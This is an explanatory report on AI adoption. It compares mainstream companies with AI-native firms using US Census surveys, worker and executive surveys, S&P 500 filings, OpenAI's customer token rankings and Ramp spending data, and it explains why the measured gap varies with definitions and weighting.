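# How far mainstream companies trail AI-native firms in adopting AI, and what the lead depends on

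## What is an AI-native firm, and what does it mean to lag behind one?

An AI-native firm is a company that built its product or its way of working around artificial intelligence (AI) from or near the start. A mainstream company is an established business outside the AI industry, such as an insurer or a pump manufacturer, that adds AI to its existing products, systems and routines. AI here mostly means large language models, the software behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which produces text and computer code in response to written instructions. Both kinds of company use AI, but AI-native firms generally use it for far more of their work. How far mainstream companies trail depends a good deal on which firms one picks as the leaders and what one measures.

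### Who counts as AI-native

The term "AI-native" has no agreed definition. *A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (Cao et al., 2025) found that it was widely used for software but that its meaning was still shifting. Some investors define AI-native applications by what they achieve, such as overcoming the usual limits of speed and cost, while some mobile developers define them as applications built with AI models as basic components. Writers who apply the term to companies are no more consistent.

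In its narrowest use, "AI-native firm" means an AI laboratory, a company that develops the models themselves. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes an "AI-native venture" as a firm whose core purpose has been AI development since its founding. Such a firm builds its core systems at the technical frontier and buys the rest off the shelf. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fit this description.

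Research on startups uses the term more broadly. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) applies it to "firms built around AI capabilities", which need not develop their own models. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* gives the example of FazeShift, a startup whose team of ten handles invoicing and collections work for which a conventional supplier would typically need a much larger staff. Such a startup might not qualify under Castellacci's definition, because he would call it a co-inventor if it puts someone else's model to a new use.

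Elsewhere the term refers to how a firm works, whatever it sells. Microsoft's *What can AI-native startups teach the rest of us* describes AI-native companies as often organizing teams around projects and goals instead of departments such as marketing, because AI makes it easier for staff to take on unfamiliar tasks. A travel agency could be AI-native in this sense. Kim and Koning separate the two ideas into a product channel (AI in what the firm sells) and a process channel (AI in how its people work). The distinction is useful because a startup can sell an AI product and still do its own accounts by hand.

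Some mainstream companies also use AI ambitiously. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG applied an AI assistant, which the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors, to about 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Castellacci, who describes the case, notes that KPMG trained no new model and that competitors can't buy the records that make the assistant useful. KPMG is still a mainstream company by the definition above because it added AI to a service it already sold.

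The size of the gap can depend heavily on which firm represents "AI-native firms". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that employees of an insurer each hand AI two hours' worth of work a week. The figure is four hours at a startup that sells AI software but runs its office conventionally, 20 at a travel agency that runs on AI, and 40 at an AI laboratory. The insurer then trails the startup by a factor of two, the travel agency by a factor of ten, and the laboratory by a factor of twenty.

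AI laboratories have excellent records of their own AI use, but their experience is probably a poor guide to what other firms could do soon. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study from OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared the company's workers with outside organisations and individual users. They treat OpenAI's workers as a view of the frontier, but warn that the company does not represent the typical organisation because its staff know the models well, have no usage limits, and share what they learn with each other. A gap measured against such a firm therefore shows how far other firms are from nearly ideal conditions for using AI.

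OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a recurring report on the company's business customers, defines leaders differently, as the tenth of customers with the heaviest use per person in a given month. Membership depends only on that month's use, so the group can include an old manufacturer and exclude an AI startup that was in it the month before. Some customers will always make up the top tenth, so only the size of their lead and how it changes are informative.

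### Chatbots, agents and tokens

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, whereas a chatbot answers one message at a time. An agent can search files, run commands, and create or change documents, while a person supervises or checks the result.

A salesperson might need to write a proposal for a returning customer. With a chatbot, she pastes in the customer's email and a few notes and gets a one-page draft within a minute. She then looks up the customer's last order, corrects the prices, moves the text into the company template and sends it. With an agent, she provides access to the company's systems and gives one instruction. The agent finds the customer's record in the sales database, reads earlier proposals, takes current prices from the price list, fills in the template and saves the document for her to review. OpenAI describes a similar set-up in which the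 agent also uses the sales team's written playbook.

The line between the two is blurry. ChatGPT can browse the web and run code, and some exchanges with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, are plain conversation. Johnston and colleagues found that during one week in June 2026, 60% of exchanges with Codex and 22% of those with ChatGPT used an external tool at least once.

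Models read and write in tokens, which are small units of text or code. A short common word is usually one token, and a longer word may take several. AI companies can automatically count output tokens, the ones a model produces, so they are a convenient but rough measure of how much work people give to AI. In the example, the chatbot might produce 1,000 output tokens and the agent 50,000 (invented figures again), since the agent's plans, search commands and discarded drafts all count. The customer receives a proposal of the same length either way, and although the agent has done more of the job, it hasn't done fifty times more. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value because a short answer can be worth much more than a long one.

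### Adoption and depth of use

Adoption is whether a firm uses AI at all, and depth of use is how much work an adopting firm gives to it. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins, a distinction they drew long before AI. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that traditional statistics count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses a technology or all of them do.

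Average use is adoption multiplied by depth. Comin and Mestieri give the example of payment cards, where the number of card transactions per person equals the share of people who have a card times the transactions per cardholder. Similarly, if 50 of 100 equal-sized firms use AI, and each gives it ten hours of work per employee a month, the average across all 100 is five hours. Adoption can then only double, but depth might grow tenfold. Once most firms have adopted AI, nearly all the remaining difference between them is in depth.

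Depth of AI adoption has no single scale. Johnston and colleagues argue that with agents it matters what work people delegate, how much of it the system executes, and whether people begin to organise their routines around delegation. Castellacci adds that a firm may have many AI applications at once, such as a purchased assistant in one department and a model built in-house in another, so any single figure for the whole firm averages over different things. He also criticises researchers for using "adopting", "using" and "innovating with" AI interchangeably.

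### Reading the gap on a curve

When researchers plot the share of firms that have adopted a technology against time, the points usually form an S. Adoption creeps along at first, climbs steeply, then levels off as few candidates remain. One explanation is that firms learn about a technology from those that already have it, so word travels slowly while adopters are rare. Another is that firms differ in what adoption costs them and what they gain, and those with the least to gain wait longest. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

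L(t) = c / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))),

where t is time, c is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a places the curve earlier or later on the calendar. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling.

The table uses invented round numbers to show the percentage of office tasks that a firm hands to AI. Leaders and followers move along the same roughly S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 80%, with followers two years behind.

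| Year | Leaders | Followers | Gap in points | Leaders as a multiple of followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 (now) | 40 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| 6 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 1.25 |

The vertical gap is how much more the leaders use today, which is 30 points (40 against 10) or a factor of four. The horizontal gap is a length of time, and it can be measured in two ways. Time behind is how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. The leaders were at 10 in year 2, so the followers are two years behind. Catch-up time is how long the followers would need, at their present growth, to reach the leaders' current level. They gained five points over the past year and have 30 to go, so at that pace they need six years. If their use instead keeps doubling every year, as it did over the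 past year, they need only two.

Time behind is therefore based only on past data, while catch-up time is a forecast that depends on assumptions about growth. Neither gives the date when the followers would draw level with the leaders. When the followers reach 40, in year 6, the leaders are already at 70.

The readings can also move in different directions. Between year 4 and year 5, the gap grows from 30 points to 40, shrinks from a factor of four to a factor of three, and stays at two years. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models rich and poor countries on the same pattern. The poorer economy follows the richer one's automation curve a fixed number of years later, yet the income it loses through the delay keeps growing during the transition. So a report that the gap between firms is widening may be true even if followers are no further behind in years.

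The horizontal reading predates the current wave of AI. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) proposed "time distance", the gap in time between two series reaching the same level, as a complement to the usual vertical comparison. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) had already applied the idea to countries. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Measuring lags in years makes it possible to compare them across technologies such as electricity, personal computers and AI. The method also needs a long record only for the leader.

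It is hard to measure how many years a company trails an AI-native firm. A startup that opened last year with agents in every job never used AI as lightly as an insurer does today, so there is no past date when the startup was at the insurer's current level. Measuring the lag in years makes sense when the comparison is with a group of firms with some history, or with a laboratory old enough to have begun with light use.

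The table also assumes that followers will level off at the same point as leaders. If mainstream companies levelled off at 30, they would never reach 40, even though they are two years behind today. Comin and Mestieri, comparing countries, treat late arrival and lower long-run use as separate differences. They also report that the S-curve often fits badly when the measure includes depth. The curve failed in 53% of the 3,921 combinations of technology and country that researchers could assess. Because the table shows depth, real data are likely to be much less tidy than it suggests.

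### Why forecasters care about the lag

Average AI use across the economy stays close to the followers' level. If the leaders in the table employ one worker in a hundred, average use across all workers in year 4 is 10.3, barely above the followers' 10. Large effects on output and jobs can therefore come years after AI becomes capable of producing them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its deployment and of the social change that follows. In one survey it discusses, AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task decades before labour is fully automated.

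Delays in adopting AI vary widely by type of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. It notes that experts disagree about whether such gaps will narrow quickly. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) expect at least some delay because firms also needed time to restructure their operations around earlier technologies.

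*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Some of the disagreement about economic effects probably comes from different assumptions about how quickly ordinary companies follow the leaders.

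## How many mainstream companies use AI, and why do the counts disagree?

Researchers measure adoption more often than any other part of the gap. AI-native firms are a small minority of businesses, so national counts of AI use mostly describe mainstream companies. Published figures for business use in late 2025 range from 18% to 88%, and the figure from a survey of workers is 41%.

### The official US count

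The main official source for the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau carries out every two weeks. It samples about 1.2 million businesses, excluding farms and businesses without employees. The bureau splits the sample into six panels and contacts one panel of about 200,000 in each round, so each firm gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. Most firms don't reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, is based on answers from about 117,000 businesses over the winter of 2025–26, a response rate of around 10%.

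When the Census Bureau first asked firms about AI, in September 2023, 3.7% said they used it. By late 2025 the share was about 10% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). At that time the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. This wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

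In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead. The first survey with the new wording gave 17.3%. A pump manufacturer whose marketing staff were already writing brochures with ChatGPT could correctly have answered no in September and yes in November without changing anything it did. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump in adoption that never happened.

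The old series can't easily be converted into the new one either, because the change in wording affected reported use more in some industries than in others. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), shows that when the question changed, reported use rose by 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points) and by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points). Manufacturers had presumably been using AI more in their offices than on the factory floor.

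The new series has climbed. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a data consultancy's page republishing the Census results, gives 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Small changes from one survey to the next mean little. For example, the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026 and was back at 18.9% a month later.

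Following an executive order, the bureau changed the question again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. The software developer Simon Willison compared the wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) and wondered whether the new name would affect the answers. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so any effect looks small so far. About a quarter of US employer businesses were using AI at the start of November 2026.

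### Size and industry

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Below 50 employees the rates are between 21% and 24%, with firms of one to four employees slightly ahead of those with five to 19. Bonney and colleagues call this pattern J-shaped. One likely reason for the higher rate among the smallest firms is that young firms tend to be small, and Allen cites two studies in which younger firms were generally active users of AI.

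A dip in large companies' reported AI use in 2025 didn't mark a lasting retreat. That September, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data in which the rate among firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14% in July to about 12%. Some of the fall may have been noise. Firms of that size supplied only 2.2% of BTOS responses in late 2025, or about 440 of the 20,000 in a typical round. Averaging six rounds raises the sample to around 2,600, for which a rough calculation gives a margin of error of a little over one point either way, so a two-point fall is borderline. The old question also missed large firms' use of AI outside production. Under the new wording, the rate for the same group was around 30% in February 2026 and has risen by ten points since.

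AI use varies about as much by industry as by firm size. In the Census Bureau's figures for early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports rates below 10% in construction, transportation, and accommodation and food services. Garcia Luna suggests that large firms may gain more from AI because they handle more repetitive work, such as thousands of invoices or customer inquiries. The effects of size and industry also compound. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The term "mainstream company" therefore covers firms with very different adoption rates, from large banks to building contractors.

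### How much of the firm AI reaches

The regular BTOS question doesn't measure how extensively firms use AI, so between November 2025 and February 2026 the Census Bureau added questions about 15 business functions, from human resources to research and development. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three functions or fewer. Since 18% of firms used AI at all, only about 8% of US firms used it in four or more.

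Companies that used AI most commonly did so in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. This probably helps explain why so few companies reported using AI when asked the old question, which covered one of the areas where AI was used least.

The bureau also asked what workers did with AI. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About 65% of firms used it for three tasks or fewer. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only supported tasks people were already doing, without replacing tasks or creating new ones.

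Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. So in at least one firm in twenty, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. The reverse also happens, for instance when a company runs an automated system that no employee operates directly. The same respondent can therefore give two different answers about whether a firm uses AI.

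### What other surveys find

Workers report more AI use than firms do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. The respondents come from a commercial online panel, not a random sample, but the researchers select and weight them to match official statistics. In earlier work, they found that the survey agreed closely with government data on employment, hours and earnings, and with other surveys on ChatGPT use.

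The survey asks employed people whether they use generative AI for their job, and any amount counts. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that 40.7% did in late 2025 and 45.2% did in the second quarter of 2026. But in November 2025, only 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but most of the people who do a given task use AI to help with it in fewer than 3% of individual job tasks.

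Executives give higher figures still. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior leaders about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty in November 2025. Allen weighted the firms by number of employees and found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models. *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

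Europe's official figure is close to the American one. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 19.95% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that the rate was 7.7% in 2021 and now exceeds 60% in the information and communication sector. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms while the Census Bureau includes them, but this probably matters less than it seems to, because American firms with fewer than ten employees use AI about as often as those with 10 to 49.

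McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, reports the highest figure. *AI at work but not at scale* reports that 88% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey said their organisation used AI, but only 7% said it had fully scaled AI across the organisation. A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) put use at 89%. McKinsey defined use as regular use in at least one business function. Earlier editions used other definitions (in 2017, use in a core part of the business or at scale), so the long rise in McKinsey's charts combines figures that are not fully comparable.

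AI adoption can also be measured from payments instead of surveys. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, based on data from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. Ramp's customers may not be representative of American businesses, and payment data don't capture employees' use of free chatbots.

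### Reading annual reports instead

All these surveys set a low bar for use. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) set a higher one for the roughly 500 large US companies in the S&P 500 share index. It relied on the annual report that each company must file with the US securities regulator. The researchers expected less exaggeration in these filings than in other company statements, because the law forbids materially false statements in them.

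They extracted every paragraph containing an AI-related term. They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, grade each company from 1 to 5, and checked results by hand. A score of 1 means no evidence of current adoption, 2 means the company is exploring AI, and 3 means it has AI in particular products or processes. A 4 requires AI in production with explicit expectations of savings or revenue, and a 5 requires AI to be at the core of the company's strategy and operations. In the 2024 reports, FedEx scored 4 for using AI to improve its operations, and Best Buy scored 2 for training staff to help customers.

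In 2025, the filings of 18% of companies showed no adoption, while 10% of companies scored 4 and 11% scored 5. Together, the companies scoring 4 or 5 made up 21% of the index, up from 5% in 2022. Technology companies account for much of that 21%, since 62% of them scored 4 or 5. The other companies in the index are a better guide to mainstream adoption. Roughly one in seven of them scored 4 or 5, and only about 4% scored 5.

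Filings can miss AI use. A firm may use AI widely but not consider it important enough to tell investors, and the requirement for stated financial expectations excludes firms that use AI without stating any. Even so, average scores by industry correlate fairly well with the BTOS rates, at 0.76.

The table puts the main counts side by side.

| Count | Whose answers, and how much each counts | What counts as use | Share |
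|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, end of 2025 | US firms, each counting once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| BTOS, same period | US firms, counting in proportion to their employees | The same | 32% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU enterprises with at least 10 employees | Use of AI technologies | 20% |
| Worker survey, late 2025 | Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI for the job | 41% |
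| Executive survey, November 2025 | US firms, counting in proportion to their employees | AI of any kind | 78% |
| McKinsey survey, 2025 | Staff answering for their organisations | AI in at least one function | 88% |
| S&P 500 filings, 2025 | Large US companies, graded by researchers | AI in production with expected financial results, or deeper | 21% |

### Why one economy yields 18%, 41% and 88%

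In a hypothetical town with ten employers, nine are shops with ten workers each and the tenth is a hospital with 910. Only the hospital uses AI. Adoption is 10% if each employer counts once, but 91% if employers are weighted by staff, because 910 of the town's 1,000 workers are at the hospital. If 300 of the hospital's employees use AI themselves, a survey of all the town's workers gives a third correct figure, 30%.

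American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more, under 1% of the total, provide 56% of the jobs. Large firms also use AI more, so the same Census Bureau survey answers produce an adoption rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

Allen thinks differences of this kind are most likely the main reason the surveys disagree, but they probably explain less of the gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives' than that implies. The Bureau's 32% and the executives' 78% both cover US firms in late 2025, and both are weighted by employment. Weighting raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, so something else must explain the remaining 46 points.

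Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how people interpret the question. "AI" can include fraud detection or sales forecasting that a company has run for years, and the executives' figure falls to 54% when it covers only language models. Allen also suggests that BTOS respondents may still have substantial uses in mind because of how the bureau framed the question for two years. About 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025, but even if all of their firms used AI, the unweighted rate would rise only to about 29%. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI.

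The worker survey suggests that the Census figure undercounts light use. If anyone at a firm uses AI for work, then in a loose sense the firm uses it. The share of workers at AI-using firms should therefore be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI, and usually a good deal higher, since not everyone at those firms uses it. Yet the Census Bureau found that AI-using firms accounted for 32% of employment, when 41% of workers said they used AI. The populations differ a little (the worker survey also includes government employees), but hardly enough to explain why the Census figure is lower. Many firms must either not know that their staff use AI or not count it as use by the business.

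McKinsey's 88% is high partly because it counts companies that regularly use AI in even one department, and partly because the survey over-represents large companies. In the 2026 survey, 595 of the 1,630 respondents in the breakdown by revenue worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Such companies are a tiny fraction of all firms, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that they were well ahead of smaller ones in scaling AI. The figure falls to 7% when only companies that have fully scaled AI are counted.

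The definition matters just as much when the companies and the evidence stay the same. In the S&P 500 study, 92% of banks scored 3 or higher, meaning they had AI in at least some products or processes, but only 8% scored 4 or higher. A researcher could use these filings to report, accurately, either that nearly all large American banks use AI or that few have made it a substantial part of their business.

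### Which count to use

The BTOS is the best US source for the share of businesses that use AI, and Allen reaches the same conclusion. The survey covers firms of every size and provides a new figure every two weeks, but figures should be compared over time only if the question was worded the same way. For large companies, the rate among firms with 250 or more employees is a better measure than the national average, which mostly reflects very small firms.

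The worker survey is a better measure of how many people work with AI, because it doesn't depend on managers knowing what their staff do. The executive survey gives something closer to an upper limit on how many people work where AI is available. McKinsey's headline figure is of little use for measuring progress now that it is near 90%. Its figure for scaling can still rise much further, and among organisations that use AI it rose from 38% to 44% between 2025 and 2026.

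The S&P 500 scores come closest to measuring whether established companies have built AI into their business, but they cover only very large companies. It is easier to compare industries than to say how many companies use AI, because several of the measures rank industries in much the same order. None of the yes-or-no counts measures how much more deeply AI-native firms use AI.

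## How much more do the leading firms use AI than the rest?

In June 2026, the heaviest users among OpenAI's business customers generated about eight times as many output tokens per user as customers in the middle. The gap is much larger in AI spending per employee, where the top tenth of firms spend about 49 times as much as the median firm and the top 1% spend more than 600 times as much. Most of the difference between the two measures is probably because they cover different firms and one is per user while the other is per employee.

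### OpenAI's ranking of its customers

Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June.

Typical firms' token use also grew, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year depending on the industry, or roughly 1.3 to 1.5 over five months. The ratio still tripled between January and June, so the leaders' use must have grown more than fourfold in that time.

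The gap between leading and typical firms was largest in information and technology (11.7 times) and smallest in manufacturing (5.3 times). Typical firms use similar amounts of AI in every industry, so almost all of this variation comes from differences among the leaders. A typical manufacturer's AI use is therefore much closer to a typical software company's than to a leading manufacturer's. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the gap appears among companies of all sizes. Heavy use of AI isn't confined to young technology firms, although it is heaviest in their industry.

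Frontier firms also make more use of skills and plugins, which connect AI to a company's own work. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, such as a monthly report. A plugin bundles skills with connections to company data and tools. In a given week, 19% of active users at frontier firms used skills and 21% used plugins, so most used neither. At typical firms, the figures were 3% and 9%.

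### Why the May and August figures don't join up

OpenAI published the 8.3 figure in August 2026. Its May edition, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, reported a gap of 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025. But that edition defined the leaders as firms at the 95th percentile and counted tokens per worker instead of per active user, so the three figures don't form a single trend.

AI use per person can differ greatly depending on whether it is averaged over all workers or only those who use AI. If 200 of a company's 1,000 workers use AI and generate 200 million tokens in a month, the average is a million tokens per active user but only 200,000 per worker. The figure per active user shows how heavily people use AI once they have started, but it excludes the 800 who haven't.

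Counting only active users probably didn't raise the ratio by itself, since leading firms likely have a larger share of their staff using AI, and this measure removes that advantage. The change in the top group could have raised it, because a few extreme customers can pull up the average for the top tenth but hardly affect the 95th percentile, which is the midpoint of that group.

The May edition is still useful because it separates the number of messages from their size. The number of messages explained 36% of the gap, and OpenAI attributes the rest to longer and more complex work. If the two parts multiply, leading firms sent about 1.6 times as many messages per worker, and each message produced about 2.2 times as many tokens. Leading firms sent 16 times as many messages per worker to Codex, OpenAI's agent.

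The newest data from the company follow the average business user and not the distance between firms. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, covers requests to large reasoning models, which people typically use for harder and longer problems. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests of this kind rose 3.5 times per active user between April and November, while all requests rose only 1.4 times. Business users have therefore moved towards the strongest models much faster than they have increased their overall number of requests. (This 3.5 is growth over seven months and has nothing to do with the gap of the same size in May.)

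Departments differ little in the share of messages they send to the strongest models. For the average user in a research department, that share is only 1.18 times the average business user's.

### OpenAI's own staff

The customer ranking leaves out the AI laboratories, but the study by Johnston and colleagues covers OpenAI's staff. The table shows how far OpenAI's staff, outside organisations and individuals on personal plans had moved from ChatGPT to Codex. The 98% figure for OpenAI's staff comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, and the other figures come from Johnston and colleagues.

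| June 2026 | Individuals | Outside organisations | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | about 98% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Codex produced 63.3% of all tokens at outside organisations, though more than four in five of their users hadn't used it in the past month. The share is high because it pools everyone's tokens, so a person who generates a thousand times as many tokens as a colleague counts a thousand times as much. Among engineers at these organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. There is a similar gap inside OpenAI, where the pooled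 share is 99.8% but the average worker's share is just over 85%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

The difference in how people work is easier to interpret. At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users had five or more agents running at once at some point during the week. These users assign several jobs, check on them and review the results. At outside organisations, two-thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Plugin use shows a similar gap. At OpenAI, 95% of active users use plugins each week, more than four times the share at the leading customers.

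The median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours on an average day, equivalent to three agents running day and night. Running times outside the company were substantially lower, and the median outside user ran agents only occasionally.

These figures show that OpenAI's staff have almost completely switched to agents, while outside organisations have a small group of heavy users and a large majority who still chat. They don't compare how many tokens an OpenAI worker generates with how many someone at an insurer does. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* notes that almost nobody at outside organisations used Codex in August 2025, so the group of heavy users there formed in less than a year.

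### How much of the gap comes from agents

Agents generate far more tokens than chatbots, so part of the 8.3 may simply reflect who has switched to agents. The table shows that 17.3% of users in outside organisations used Codex, which accounted for 63.3% of the tokens. ChatGPT accounted for the other 36.7%, spread across nearly all users. The average Codex user therefore generated roughly ten times as many tokens on Codex as the average user did on ChatGPT.

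If those averages held everywhere, a firm where nobody used agents could raise its tokens per user more than eightfold by getting three-quarters of its staff to use Codex as well as ChatGPT. That increase would be as large as the whole gap between leading and typical firms. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the first people to take up agents tend to be those with the most use for them. Still, agents are probably the main reason the gap grew in early 2026, when their use was also growing rapidly.

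This makes 8.3 a reasonable measure of how unevenly agents have spread, but a poor measure of how much more work the leaders get out of AI. An agent's extra output includes both waste and useful work that a person would otherwise have done, such as finding the right price.

Most AI use still seems to start with an employee during working hours, not with agents running unattended. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested whether agents work continuously without human direction, using data from Ramp, the corporate card company whose adoption figures appeared earlier. If they did, businesses would use about a seventh of their tokens (14%) on Sundays. The actual share was 9.8% in late 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. The data don't show whether employees asked for anything worthwhile.

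### Problems with the ranking

The leading group can change from month to month. If similar firms took turns rewriting an old software system, each using eight times its normal amount of AI for one month, every month's ranking would show a large gap, but no firm would stay ahead for long.

A tripling of the gap is harder to explain this way. If use varied as much between firms in June as in January, picking the leaders again in June would give about the same ratio. So customers' monthly use did become more unequal. OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that the firms furthest along are "pulling away", but showing this would require following the same firms over time.

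The ranking also includes only OpenAI's enterprise customers and only their use of OpenAI's products, but many firms buy from several suppliers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses using Ramp paid for AI in October 2026, while 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those paying for AI, paid both. A bank whose engineers use Anthropic's agents and whose office staff use ChatGPT could be a heavy user of AI but look like a typical firm in OpenAI's data. The ranking also leaves out firms that use no AI, so its typical firm is well ahead of the typical business.

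Token counts are also a poor measure of results. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Capelouto (*The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, 2026) that measuring the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult to do". Fortune (2026) pointed out that a companion paper from OpenAI found no significant link between a company's tokens per employee and its revenue per employee. But the revenue figures predate the employees' use of ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether AI later raised revenue. Token counts will become even less informative if staff start to treat them as a target. ITPro already lists "tokenmaxxing", or running up token use for its own sake, among the trends behind companies' rising AI costs.

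Finally, OpenAI sells what it is measuring. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) that Anthropic earns more when customers buy more tokens, so it has a reason to push them towards heavier use. The same applies to OpenAI, and a report that warns firms they are falling behind also encourages heavier use. Academics from Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania worked on the study of OpenAI's staff, but Johnston and colleagues disclose that two of the authors contributed as paid contractors for OpenAI. The counts themselves are probably accurate, because software records them automatically. The larger risk is in what OpenAI chooses to publish and how it describes the results. In the May edition, for example, it calls tokens "intelligence" and writes that leading firms "use 3.5x as much intelligence per worker".

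### What firms spend

Spending data from Ramp, which doesn't sell AI models, offer a partial check. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes an index based on card and bill payments from more than 70,000 US businesses. The index counts a narrow set of suppliers, mainly language model providers, AI infrastructure companies and some specialised AI-native vendors. Ramp sells tools for managing AI spending, so it has a commercial interest, but it has no obvious reason to favour one supplier's figures.

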